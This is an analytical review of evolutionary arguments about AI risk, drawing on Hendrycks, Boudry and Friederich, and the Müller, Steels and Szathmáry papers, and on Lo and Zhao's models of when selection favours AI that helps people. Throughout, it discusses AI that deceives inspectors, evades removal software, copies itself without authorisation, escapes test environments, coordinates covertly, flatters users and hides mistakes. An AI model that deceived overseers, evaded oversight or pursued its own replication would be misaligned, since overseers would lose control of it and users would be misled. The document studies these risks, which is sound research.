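| Records that no other program can read | Clients can't afford to switch | The client |

The fraud benefits the customer, so an AI can give buyers exactly what they want and still harm people. The guesses only seem to benefit the customer, and the unreadable records make it hard for customers to leave, even if they are unhappy. A better-informed buyer would avoid the guesses, but only the law or the buyer's conscience would prevent the fraud.

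Hendrycks lists being useful and merely appearing useful as separate traits that could spread. He points out that when people try to reward a model for telling the truth, they reward it for saying what they themselves believe is true. Models may then learn to flatter users or leave out inconvenient facts.

How far false usefulness spreads depends on how often buyers notice it. Suppose assistant A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and admits it doesn't know the other ten. Assistant B answers 88 correctly and invents plausible answers to the other 12. If buyers catch only two of the invented answers, they credit B with 98 correct answers, and B outsells A even though it is worse. Buyers who count the answers that look correct have to catch more than ten of the 12 before A looks better, but a buyer who drops B after noticing one invented answer only has to catch that one.

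So the inference from "buyers choose it" to "it harms them" is sound only where the product is hard to check. Hendrycks's best reason for worry is that checking gets harder as AI systems come to know more than their users. He compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests, so regulators who thought they were rewarding clean engines were rewarding engines that could pass the test.

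He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because people behave well when others might catch them. But Boehm also argued that this punishment is why humans evolved a conscience, a claim Hendrycks uses later in the paper. The punishment seems to have produced both better liars and people who are honest when nobody is looking.

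### Why altruism might leave people out

Animals and people often help one another, so natural selection doesn't always produce ruthlessness. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations for this cooperation and argues that the same mechanisms would lead AI systems to help one another and not humans.

Biologists use reciprocity, the expectation that others will return a favour, to explain some behaviour like that of vampire bats, which feed hungry members of their group. Reputation works similarly, since people are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. Both require that the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks people will have little to offer AIs that think hundreds of times faster than they do, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. At present, though, people own the computers and pay for the electricity, so reciprocity should favour helpful AI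 for as long as that lasts. Lo and Zhao build a model in which AI reproduction depends on what humans give back.

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping can spread when:

r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is one half, so the sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Between two identical copies of a model r is 1, so selection can favour any help for which b is greater than c. Between an AI and a person r is close to zero. Hendrycks's paper states the condition the wrong way round, though one of his lecture slides states it correctly. His conclusion that kin selection would make AI systems favour their own kind still holds.

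Cooperative groups can also outcompete uncooperative ones. But Hendrycks doubts that a team of advanced AI systems would gain anything from including people, just as adding toddlers to a jury wouldn't improve its verdicts. Cooperation within a group also need not extend to outsiders. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop but attack other troops without mercy.

Hendrycks argues that the possibility of more intelligent systems being more moral would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. A powerful AI aiming to maximize pleasure in the world might replace people with digital minds on the grounds that people use too much space and energy. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position one would have in it, but people who try this rarely consider that they might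 be a nonhuman animal, such as a cow.

Hendrycks also predicts "fitness convergence", in which AI systems that can edit their own values and care only about spreading outcompete the rest, until every other value disappears. This is a stronger version of Bostrom's worry about hobbyists, and it has the same weakness, because an AI can put its other values aside until the competition is over.

Hendrycks thinks natural selection would harm AI systems as well as humans. Selection drives animals into wasteful arms races in which they evolve claws and shells, and AI systems that can suffer might end up in permanent conflict. He makes this argument in reply to technologists who regard AI as humanity's rightful successor.

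### Three remedies

Hendrycks proposes carefully designing AI systems' motivations, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He expects each measure to have flaws and hopes that several together will be enough. A selection argument gives a way to check these measures, because each can work only by changing how much systems vary, what they pass on, or which of them spread.

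To shape an AI's motivations, Hendrycks suggests that it could simulate a "moral parliament". If people thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be right and two other moral theories 30% likely each, the theories would get delegates in those proportions, and the AI would do whatever the delegates agreed on after bargaining. A single developer who builds such an AI adds a new variant to the population but does nothing to help it spread. If the parliament makes the AI slower or less profitable, rivals without one will replace it. The parliament would change the outcome only if every developer adopted it, which would reduce variation, or if buyers preferred AIs that had it.

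Constraints include an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the AI takes them. It has the same difficulty, and later versions of the model may not inherit it, since anyone who can modify the model may be able to remove the module. Hendrycks also wants tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. Inspection affects fitness directly if people stop using the systems that fail inspection.

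Inspections can make selfish systems rarer without catching all of them. Suppose selfish systems leave 10% more copies than others, and inspectors catch and delete one selfish copy in ten each generation. Selfish systems then leave only 0.99 times as many copies as others (1.1 × 0.9), so they slowly become rarer. But if inspectors can never catch one kind of selfish system, which starts as one in a thousand of the selfish systems, that kind keeps its full 10% advantage. After about 73 generations, it will be a thousand times as common relative to unselfish systems as it was at the start. Hendrycks fears this result, and he adds that some systems might pass an honesty test because they had deceived themselves.

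Institutions do the most to change fitness because their rules can apply to every competitor at once. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and he credits aviation regulation with the 95% fall in American airline deaths over twenty years. International agreements would weaken the competition. He also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would act together against any system trying to seize power. The coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if it turned against people.

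None of these is mainly about inheritance, but Hendrycks comes close when he suggests building AI systems that can't multiply without human help, much as some algae live inside coral and give it most of the food they make. He calls this an artificial imposition that evolution may eventually get around. He also recommends giving AI systems no legal rights for several decades, so that people remain free to decide which ones to delete.

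### The argument after March 2023

Three months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, included the argument in a chapter on the "AI race". The chapter begins with armies and companies. Military leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. Ford was losing customers to imports, so it rushed the Pinto from design to production in 25 months. The car's fuel tank could explode in a collision. The chapter redescribes these pressures as evolution only after giving these examples.

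Much of this evidence concerns incentives rather than selection, since the generals could make their gamble in a single war with no successors. The chapter's best case for selection among companies is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later also decided that it had to sell products. This shows that a company may have to compete to keep its influence, but not that the resulting models were more selfish.

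The overview's story "Autonomous Economy" repeats the progression from email to full automation and adds ways people might become unable to go back. Charming AI companions become hard to delete because their users love them. People stop learning skills they no longer need, and some campaign for AI rights. The suggested remedies are more political than those in March. One is public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would reduce the number of competitors, and therefore both variation and pressure.

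The argument then appeared in Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its section *Evolutionary Pressures* says that developers will copy "more useful-seeming models", which covers both models that are useful and models that only seem to be. It also says that selection acts on information and, at that level, tends to produce selfishness. If selfish information is just information that gets itself copied, this claim is true almost by definition and doesn't establish whether the copying hurts anyone.

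In August 2024 Hendrycks argued in TIME for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The state's governor vetoed it the following month.

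## Whether AI evolution is closer to breeding or to the wild

Hendrycks argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans, and he counts a company's choice of model as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich object that his definition is broad enough to cover dog breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness follows only when nobody directs the selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can get them by a process that meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

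### How Darwinian a process can be

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 described evolving populations as points in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like the textbook cases of natural selection. In those cases, copying is faithful but not perfect, and individuals succeed mainly because of their own traits. Small changes in design make small differences to success, so a population can improve step by step. Offspring inherit from one or two parents, so lines of descent branch like a tree.

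Boudry and Friederich care most about another dimension, how far intelligent agents direct the process. An engineer can design a variant instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and a breeder can decide which variants reproduce. They think the breeder's decision matters more, because a breeder who relies entirely on random mutations can still keep only the gentlest puppies for breeding.

| | Flu viruses | Pedigree dogs | AI models |
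|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Copying errors | Mutation and planned matings | Mostly design and training |
| Inheritance | One parent, with some swapping between strains | Two parents | Many earlier models, including rivals' |
| Typical size of a change | Small | Small | Often large |
| Who controls reproduction | Nobody | Breeders | Developers, influenced by customers |

By these measures, AI models are even further from the wild than dogs are. Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as the test of domestication, and by that test even house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, object that domestic species have also arisen through interactions other than human control. If they are right, "domestication" may be the wrong word, but the argument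 about AI depends only on human control of reproduction.

Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits that spread will depend on what the breeders want.

One argument that AI evolution is closer to breeding was that GPT-4 had not produced GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. AI systems have since taken on more of the development work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. This is still breeding as long as people set the tests and decide which versions to release, but people are making fewer of the decisions than before.

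### Foresight without control

A process can be less Darwinian without being less dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lineages, because the lineages no longer stay separate. But bacteria also share genes across lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with AI, which could find and copy useful code without waiting for the right mutation.

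Foresight can also speed up a change in the wrong direction, as Lo and Zhao's model shows. In the model, individuals choose between two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. With any other fraction f, the growth it loses each generation is:

Loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

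If p is 70% and 60% of the lineage choose the first action, the loss is about 2% a generation. Suppose the agents then generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, but the test wrongly treats 50% as ideal. As the agents move from 60% to 50%, their scores improve but the loss rises to about 8%. Testing more variants only speeds up this shift. Natural selection acting on real results can eventually correct the population, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may take a long time.

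So Boudry and Friederich's argument requires breeders who test for the right things as well as having foresight. They acknowledge that a competitive market could produce outcomes none of its members intended, but point to the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

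These cases show that competition can reward safety, but they are weaker evidence about faults that nobody notices, since Pan Am suffered for its failures only after a bomb exposed them. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor, which makes its failures harder to list in advance, and that engineers understand AI systems less well than aircraft. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes, though they also acknowledge that some of those breeders' crops turned out poisonous.

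An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness. They add that a Darwinian version would require deceit and dominance to build up over many generations without developers effectively selecting against them. But the first deceptive system doesn't have to come from selection. Training might produce it by accident, or it might have an instrumental reason to deceive, as Omohundro's argument suggests. Selection could then spread the trait.

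Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI that reproduces without supervision. AI systems would have "gone feral" if they copied themselves as computer viruses do, with variations, and competed for computing time and money. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme case, in which an army walls off a jungle where robots fight for control of a factory that copies the winners. Boudry and Friederich expect AI shaped in that way to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

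They doubt that even feral AI would evolve blindly for long, because a superintelligent system could plan its own evolution. A single system perhaps could, but a thousand competing systems might each plan well and still have no control over which of them multiplied. The companies in Critch's production web also have intelligent managers, none of whom can stop the other companies from automating.

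### The warning about evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think current trends may soon produce such systems, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

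They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI, so the two sides agree that the ecosystem scenario is worse. They disagree about how near it is and how safe breeding is in the meantime.

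The three authors base the ecosystem scenario partly on decades of experiments with digital evolution. They write that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably emerge when programs replicate selfishly, however simple the programs are. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, short programs competed for a computer's time and memory. Some lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. Such parasites need no intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the similar example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects.

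Hendrycks feared that inspections would favour the systems that inspectors can't catch. The three authors extend this to any imperfect control on reproduction, and compare it to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running, and ten of them can evade the software that removes them. If the software deletes 99.9% of the rest, about 1,000 ordinary copies remain, and the evaders rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate and the software runs again, the evaders outnumber the rest ten to one. If the software deleted only 90% of ordinary copies each time, the two kinds would be equally common after five rounds.

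A thorough purge therefore breeds resistance faster, but it also leaves fewer copies to remove. If none of the million copies could evade the software, repeated purges would eliminate them all. People have eradicated smallpox, although Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* notes that no other human infectious disease has been eradicated. The argument also applies only to programs that can multiply between purges, which a rejected model on a developer's disk cannot do.

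Breeding has its own risk because developers select AI for intelligence. A more intelligent AI may be better at deceiving the people who control its reproduction, so the trait that developers most want could weaken their control. Breeding cows for milk, by contrast, did not make them better at escaping. This difference is the best reason to distrust the comparison with dogs. Shepherds have bred collies that are both clever and obedient, but, as the neurologist Steven Novella observes in *Evolving AI* (2026), nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than people.

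AI can also inherit acquired traits. A dog that has learned to sit doesn't pass the skill on to its puppies, but a developer can train a model further and build the next version from the result. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian. *Instrumental succession* extends the comparison to a language model's first stage of training, in which words and phrases that people often use become part of the model.

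Lo and Zhao's model supports the claim that this speeds up adaptation. Ordinary selection can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, because the few individuals that have it must first multiply. Lineages that learn and pass on what they have learned avoid this delay, and lineages that also search among variants adapt faster still if their learning is effective enough. Boudry and Friederich regard design and learning as signs that a process is less Darwinian, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see them as reasons for alarm. The model supports the latter view on speed.

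They mainly recommend that humans keep centralised, "absolute and complete" control over the reproduction of AI systems. They also want regulators to treat model variants as genetic material and to change selection pressures so that deception gives a system no advantage. According to Novella, they would run evolving systems only in isolation until people had tested and understood the results. He wonders whether a deceptive system might trick its users into releasing it.

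Absolute control would be very hard to achieve when people can already download and alter capable models at home. It would require checking what a very large number of computers were running, as Hanson thought a limit on copying ems would. It would also give whoever ran the system much of the power that Bostrom worried a singleton would have. Less ambitious controls would still help by making unauthorised copying and successful escapes rarer.

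### The exchange in July

PNAS published a short reply from Boudry, together with an answer from the three authors dated 2 July. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their view of how close it was "overstated". In his view, AI systems have been totally domesticated throughout their existence.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, began with the precautionary principle. They quoted the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then went further, arguing that when society could collapse, people must act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The declaration's wording doesn't support this, because a measure designed for the worst case may not be cost-effective.

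In *What Does AI Want?*, a reply on his blog, Boudry argued that excessive precaution can also kill people, citing countries that avoided nuclear power and burned more fossil fuels instead. But he accepted that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supported the authors' proposal for a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

The next dispute was about testing. Müller and colleagues said that people will have to judge complex evolving systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion tasks.

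Boudry granted that this was a risk but replied that breeders had always chosen dogs by how they looked and behaved. The comparison supports his argument less than he suggests. A dog breeder's mistake affects one litter at first, and the breeder can stop there, but a developer may release millions of copies with the same hidden fault, and some may encounter the rare situation on the first day.

Müller and colleagues also argued that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, could lead from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. An AI that deceives people gains leverage over them. It could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, after which selection could act without a breeder.

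Boudry answered that language models don't really deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else has no idea that it is fooling anyone, but successful deception leaves more copies of its genes. He said a deployed model's future propagation, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, and its apparent deception is an imitation of deceptive people.

Boudry's distinction matters for understanding what an AI wants, but much less for understanding what it can cause, because an AI that only imitates lying can get someone to hand over a password as easily as one that intends to deceive. His claim about propagation is also too strong, because customers may prefer an assistant that hides its mistakes, and developers may build the next model from it.

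On timing, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but said it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. This argument is fair, though the copies would also have to vary.

The last point concerned the April paper's comparison with Covid, in which Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that wild selection had shaped the virus's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI's reproduction from the start. Müller and colleagues said he had misread them. They meant only that people had known the possible routes to a new disease before 2020 and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all of them. If he is right, people may not foresee every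 route to feral AI either, which is a reason for more caution than he usually recommends.

### How bad feral AI would be

Boudry also considers what would happen after an escape. He argues that parasites rarely kill off their host populations, that many viruses become less lethal over time, and that domesticated AI could hunt down feral AI. In his replies to readers, he adds that computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s without bringing down the internet, which he calls a decades-long natural experiment.

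The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders can cope with software that copies itself, but it doesn't show how they would cope with software that also improved with each generation. Boudry and Friederich's own paper lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they reproduce without mutation. People write new ones, and security companies respond.

Whether the comparison with parasites holds depends on whether the feral AI needs people. A parasite that kills its host too quickly may lose its chance to spread. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and repair computers would be in a similar position, and selection could favour the less harmful variants. This protection would weaken as machines took over the repairs.

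A reader made a better point in Boudry's favour. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they are still more inclined to lick people than to bite them. Feral AI would likewise start with whatever traits its developers had chosen. However, *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped domestication, describes domestication as "not always a one-way process". How long feral AI kept those traits would depend on how fast it evolved.

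### Selection for flattery

The philosopher Francis Heylighen sides with Boudry and Friederich but sees a different danger in domesticated AI. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that organisms evolved to keep themselves alive, whereas people select technologies for usefulness. An AI that pleases its users spreads, so he expects submissive, flattering systems and sees no pressure towards dominance. He worries that a chatbot will agree with someone who has delusions or is thinking of suicide, and make things worse.

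Heylighen calls such an AI "the opposite of selfish". That is true in the everyday sense of the word, but by Hendrycks's definition a flatterer that spreads at its users' expense is clearly selfish. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what the word means. Both describe a market that rewards a trait because people like it, even though it harms some of them. Heylighen's paper is also a reminder that a breeder can be in full control and still choose badly, as when people bred dogs with faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe.

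### What would settle the dispute

Müller and colleagues' categories are hard to use in regulation unless someone can tell when a system has moved from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions
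- whether it has ways of producing variants
- whether rewards, sales or the need to evade removal favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the internet, cloud computers or robots

They want developers to keep lineage records showing which version came from which, and to ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They call for measurable thresholds, but most of the ones they list are rules, such as a ban on systems that acquire cloud computing by themselves.

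One useful measure of whether AI had gone feral would be the average number of further copies that an unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it, which is the same quantity as G in Hanson's model of colonisation. Suppose each copy would make three more if left alone. If people remove 80% of copies before they can reproduce, the average is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out, but if they remove only 60%, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. A sustained average above one, with later generations inheriting changes that made them harder to remove, would show that the ecosystem scenario had begun.

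One of Boudry's readers cited an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the reader's account is right, the agents could act outside human control for a time. But the escape alone doesn't establish that they left modified descendants, which is what Boudry and Friederich's concession is about.

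The other half of the dispute, about whether breeding itself goes wrong, needs different evidence. Suppose inspectors use tests that developers have never seen and find that half of all models deceive users in 2% of tasks and the other half in 4%, an average of 3%. If successors resemble their predecessors and the more deceptive models leave three successors for every one left by the others, the average will rise to 3.5%. Breeding would be favouring deception, as Hendrycks fears. If the ratio is reversed, the average will fall to 2.5%, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. If deception becomes more common although both groups leave the same number of successors, selection is not responsible, and researchers should look for the cause in training.

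## When selection would favour AI that helps people

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen called for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument on the blog Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks was putting the chance of doom above 80% at the time. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people, at least for a while, will reuse and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he doubted that most employers look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include the contracts that people can offer AI systems, as employers do with staff whose effort is hard to observe. If the systems don't mind risk, paying them by results might get the best possible work out of them. If they dislike risk, they will shirk to some extent, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

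Almost two years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still listed the evolutionary game theory of AI agents as future work. Several models followed in 2026. The most complete is Lo and Zhao's, published that November in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. It covers Cowen's first request well and his second in part.

### Copies that fail together

Samuel Butler thought in 1863 that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on people. Lo and Zhao begin with a problem for this idea. Suppose one family of AI models makes people richer, and they use the money to build data centres. Rival models that helped nobody can run in those data centres too. The helpful family does all the work of helping but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it loses ground. Helpfulness can spread only if people give helpful systems something they don't give the others.

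Lo and Zhao define a lineage as a group of copies that share an inherited policy. In each generation, or round of training and deployment, a copy either uses part of its resources on a service to people ("aligned") or uses all of them to make more copies ("self-directed"). These terms describe behaviour, so an aligned copy need not care about anybody. A lineage passes on f, the share of its copies that are aligned.

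The copies in a lineage also tend to fail together, because they share model weights, data and hardware. A security flaw or a power shortage could stop all of them at once. People then help to restore some of them, and if they prefer the ones that helped people, alignment makes an AI more likely to be restored, though it is some disadvantage in normal times.

As Hanson argued in 2008, gains and losses that hit a whole lineage multiply over time. Selection therefore favours the value of f that maximises the expected logarithm of growth:

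E[log(f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b)]

Here x_a is the number of successors an aligned copy leaves, and x_b is the number a self-directed copy leaves. Both depend on whether a shock occurs. E is the average over normal periods and shocks, weighted by their probabilities.

The figures below are an invented illustration, not Lo and Zhao's own:

| | Normal period (80% of the time) | Shock (20% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
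| Successors of an aligned copy | 1.5 | 1 |
| Successors of a self-directed copy | 2 | 0.1 |

A self-directed copy leaves more successors on average than an aligned one (1.62 against 1.4). But after eight normal periods and two shocks, a wholly self-directed lineage is only 2.6 times its original size (2⁸ × 0.1²), while a wholly aligned one is 25.6 times. A lineage grows most, to 29.3 times its original size, when 71% of its copies are aligned, the value of f that maximises the formula.

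If people restored aligned and unaligned copies equally, the aligned copies would still leave fewer successors in normal periods and would gain no advantage after a shock. The favoured share would then be zero, however much people helped.

The result is also relevant to Cowen's question about whether AI systems are risk-averse, because a lineage that follows this rule behaves as if it were averse to risks that affect all its copies at once.

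### How the advantage disappears

In the illustration, suppose that copies can restore themselves at a rate of 0.1, and that human help adds 0.9 for every aligned copy and nothing for the others. Changing one of these figures at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Help reaches 80% of aligned copies and 20% of self-directed ones | 39% |
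| Help reaches 70% of aligned copies and 30% of self-directed ones | 0% |
| Copies can restore themselves at a rate of 0.5 | 36% |
| Copies can restore themselves at a rate of 0.9 | 0% |
| Four times as many copies share the same total help | 44% |
| Nine times as many copies share the same total help | 0% |

Lo and Zhao prove that thresholds like these exist in general. When people direct their help too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment, even among AI systems that cannot recover without people. The same is true, even if people target their help perfectly, once AI systems can restore themselves well enough. AI systems can reach this second threshold while people are still much better at restoring them than they are at restoring themselves. For example, if shocks come in one generation out of fifty and helping takes a tenth of a copy's resources, alignment disappears once a lineage's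 capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what people can provide.

With the same figures and no self-restoration, people would have to direct their help correctly about 86% of the time to sustain any alignment. Even if they always directed it correctly, they would sustain only 20% alignment, because insurance against a rare event is worth little.

A lineage could also spend resources on its own backups. Suppose people help 95% of aligned copies and 5% of self-directed ones, and alignment again uses a tenth of a copy's resources. Once spending that tenth on backups provides 90% of the restoration that people can provide, selection switches from favouring alignment to favouring backups. If a shock occurs in one generation out of twenty, the aligned share then drops from about 45% to zero. A small technical improvement could therefore change behaviour greatly.

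Growth in the number of AI systems can do the same without any technical improvement, as the last rows of the table show. If a lineage can keep growing without human help, each copy's share of that help eventually becomes negligible, and alignment disappears permanently. This applies to help that has to be divided among the copies, such as replacement chips or engineers' time, but not to a software patch, which can serve every copy.

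### Paying for help in normal times

People do not have to wait for a failure to favour helpful AI. They can give it more computing power, data or money in normal periods as well. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours complete alignment when:

r × B ≥ c

Here B is the reward and c is the cost of helping, both as fractions of what a self-directed copy earns, and r is an aligned copy's chance of getting the reward minus a self-directed copy's chance. If those chances are 90% and 10%, r is 0.8, and a reward of 12.5% covers a cost of 10%. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with accurate targeting of the reward in place of relatedness.

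This part of the model is closest to what Cowen had in mind, since the reward works like a simple contract that pays for results. It also describes the present better than the insurance argument does, because customers and developers choose among models all the time. It is a direct reply to Hendrycks too, since it shows that selection can favour AI that helps people even when helping is expensive, provided that people recognise the help and pay enough for it.

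AI that helps people is difficult to recognise. A shopkeeper who checks her AI accountant's work benefits herself, but she has much less reason to find out whether the program helps its other users cheat their suppliers. Cowen's point that people choose AI that pleases them is therefore stronger for an AI's services to its buyer than for its effects on everybody else.

Lo and Zhao treat this as a public-goods problem. In their model, some people check which AI systems deserve help and others help indiscriminately. Checking takes effort, so if everyone shares its benefits equally, the people who check always do worse than those who don't. Checking then dies out, along with the alignment it supported.

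If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many people check. Above a critical number, AI systems become more aligned, which makes checking more worthwhile. Below it, checking achieves almost nothing and disappears. The critical number falls as AI becomes more important in people's lives, but the habit of checking may be gone by then.

Lo and Zhao treat checking AI as an inherited human trait that spreads or dies out over generations. This is hard to take literally, because a hospital can cancel its AI audits this year to save money. Governments can also pay inspectors out of taxes, as many do for food safety, and then nobody gains by leaving the work to others. The result is therefore a good argument for funding inspection collectively, but only weak evidence that inspection will vanish.

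### When some alignment is too little

Selection settles on the aligned share that is best for the lineage's growth, and nothing ensures that this share is enough for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can grow without limit, human survival requires an aligned share above:

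harm / (harm + benefit)

If a self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, the required share of aligned copies is 50%, so the 71% in the illustration is enough. If it does three times as much harm, the required share is 75%, and 71% is too low. Selection would still favour mostly helpful AI in that case, but the human population would eventually fall towards zero if AI could outgrow it without human help.

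People are safer if AI cannot restore itself at all. As human numbers fall, people can restore fewer AI systems, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population then has less effect on people, which stops human numbers from falling to zero. This partly supports Butler's hope, though such dependence doesn't guarantee that people will prosper.

When AI can restore itself but still benefits from human help, the outcome can depend on chance. A growing human population can offer more help, which favours more alignment, and a shrinking one has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, changing only when the shocks came. In 52% of them, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations. In one pair of runs, people did well in the run with five early shocks and badly in the run with only one, because the five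 shocks held back AI numbers while the human population grew.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions with no rewards in normal times and no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. Making shocks more frequent, improving targeting, reducing the resources needed to help and lowering the required share together raised the figure to 99.7%. Keeping the original ranges but adding a 20% reward in normal times raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao warn that these figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows the realistic ranges. The results do suggest that rewards in normal times could matter a great deal.

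Direct human control can also favour helpful AI, but imperfect inspection may reward systems that only look helpful, and the gains may fade once control ends.

### The assumptions that matter most

The insurance argument assumes shocks that eliminate copies unless somebody restores them. Lo and Zhao have no record of such shocks, so they cannot estimate how often they happen. Developers usually keep backups of their models, and after an ordinary outage they restart whatever their customers were using. If destructive shocks are very rare, restoration will support very little alignment, and alignment will depend almost entirely on rewards in normal times.

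Lo and Zhao also assume that each copy acts independently, so a lineage can contain a mixture of aligned and unaligned copies. If all the copies act alike, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the illustration, it would favour full alignment only until the rate at which copies could restore themselves reached about 0.42, compared with 0.9 when they act independently.

AI agents can coordinate. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in summer 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each started in an isolated environment. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

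Many of the results also describe an end state that selection may take a very long time to reach. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulated cases, the AI population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the share that selection favoured. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. In one case the aligned share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after controls ended, although selection would eventually reduce it to 20%. Early good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about what selection will sustain. The long delay also gives people time to change the rewards, and Yudkowsky's objection about too few generations applies to selection for helpful AI as much as to selection for harmful AI.

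More capable AI could anticipate which behaviour people reward and adopt it before selection favours it, or try to influence the people who give the rewards. Lo and Zhao leave such planning out of their model.

### Other models

Brennan, Lo and Zhao study an AI that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In their simplest example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that chose correctly reproduce. A lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. As in Lo and Zhao's model of how fast AI adapts, the fastest-growing lineage matches the environment's odds, so each copy chooses the task with 80% probability and good conduct with 20%. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task. Brennan and colleagues point out that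 a badly designed environment would train bad conduct just as effectively.

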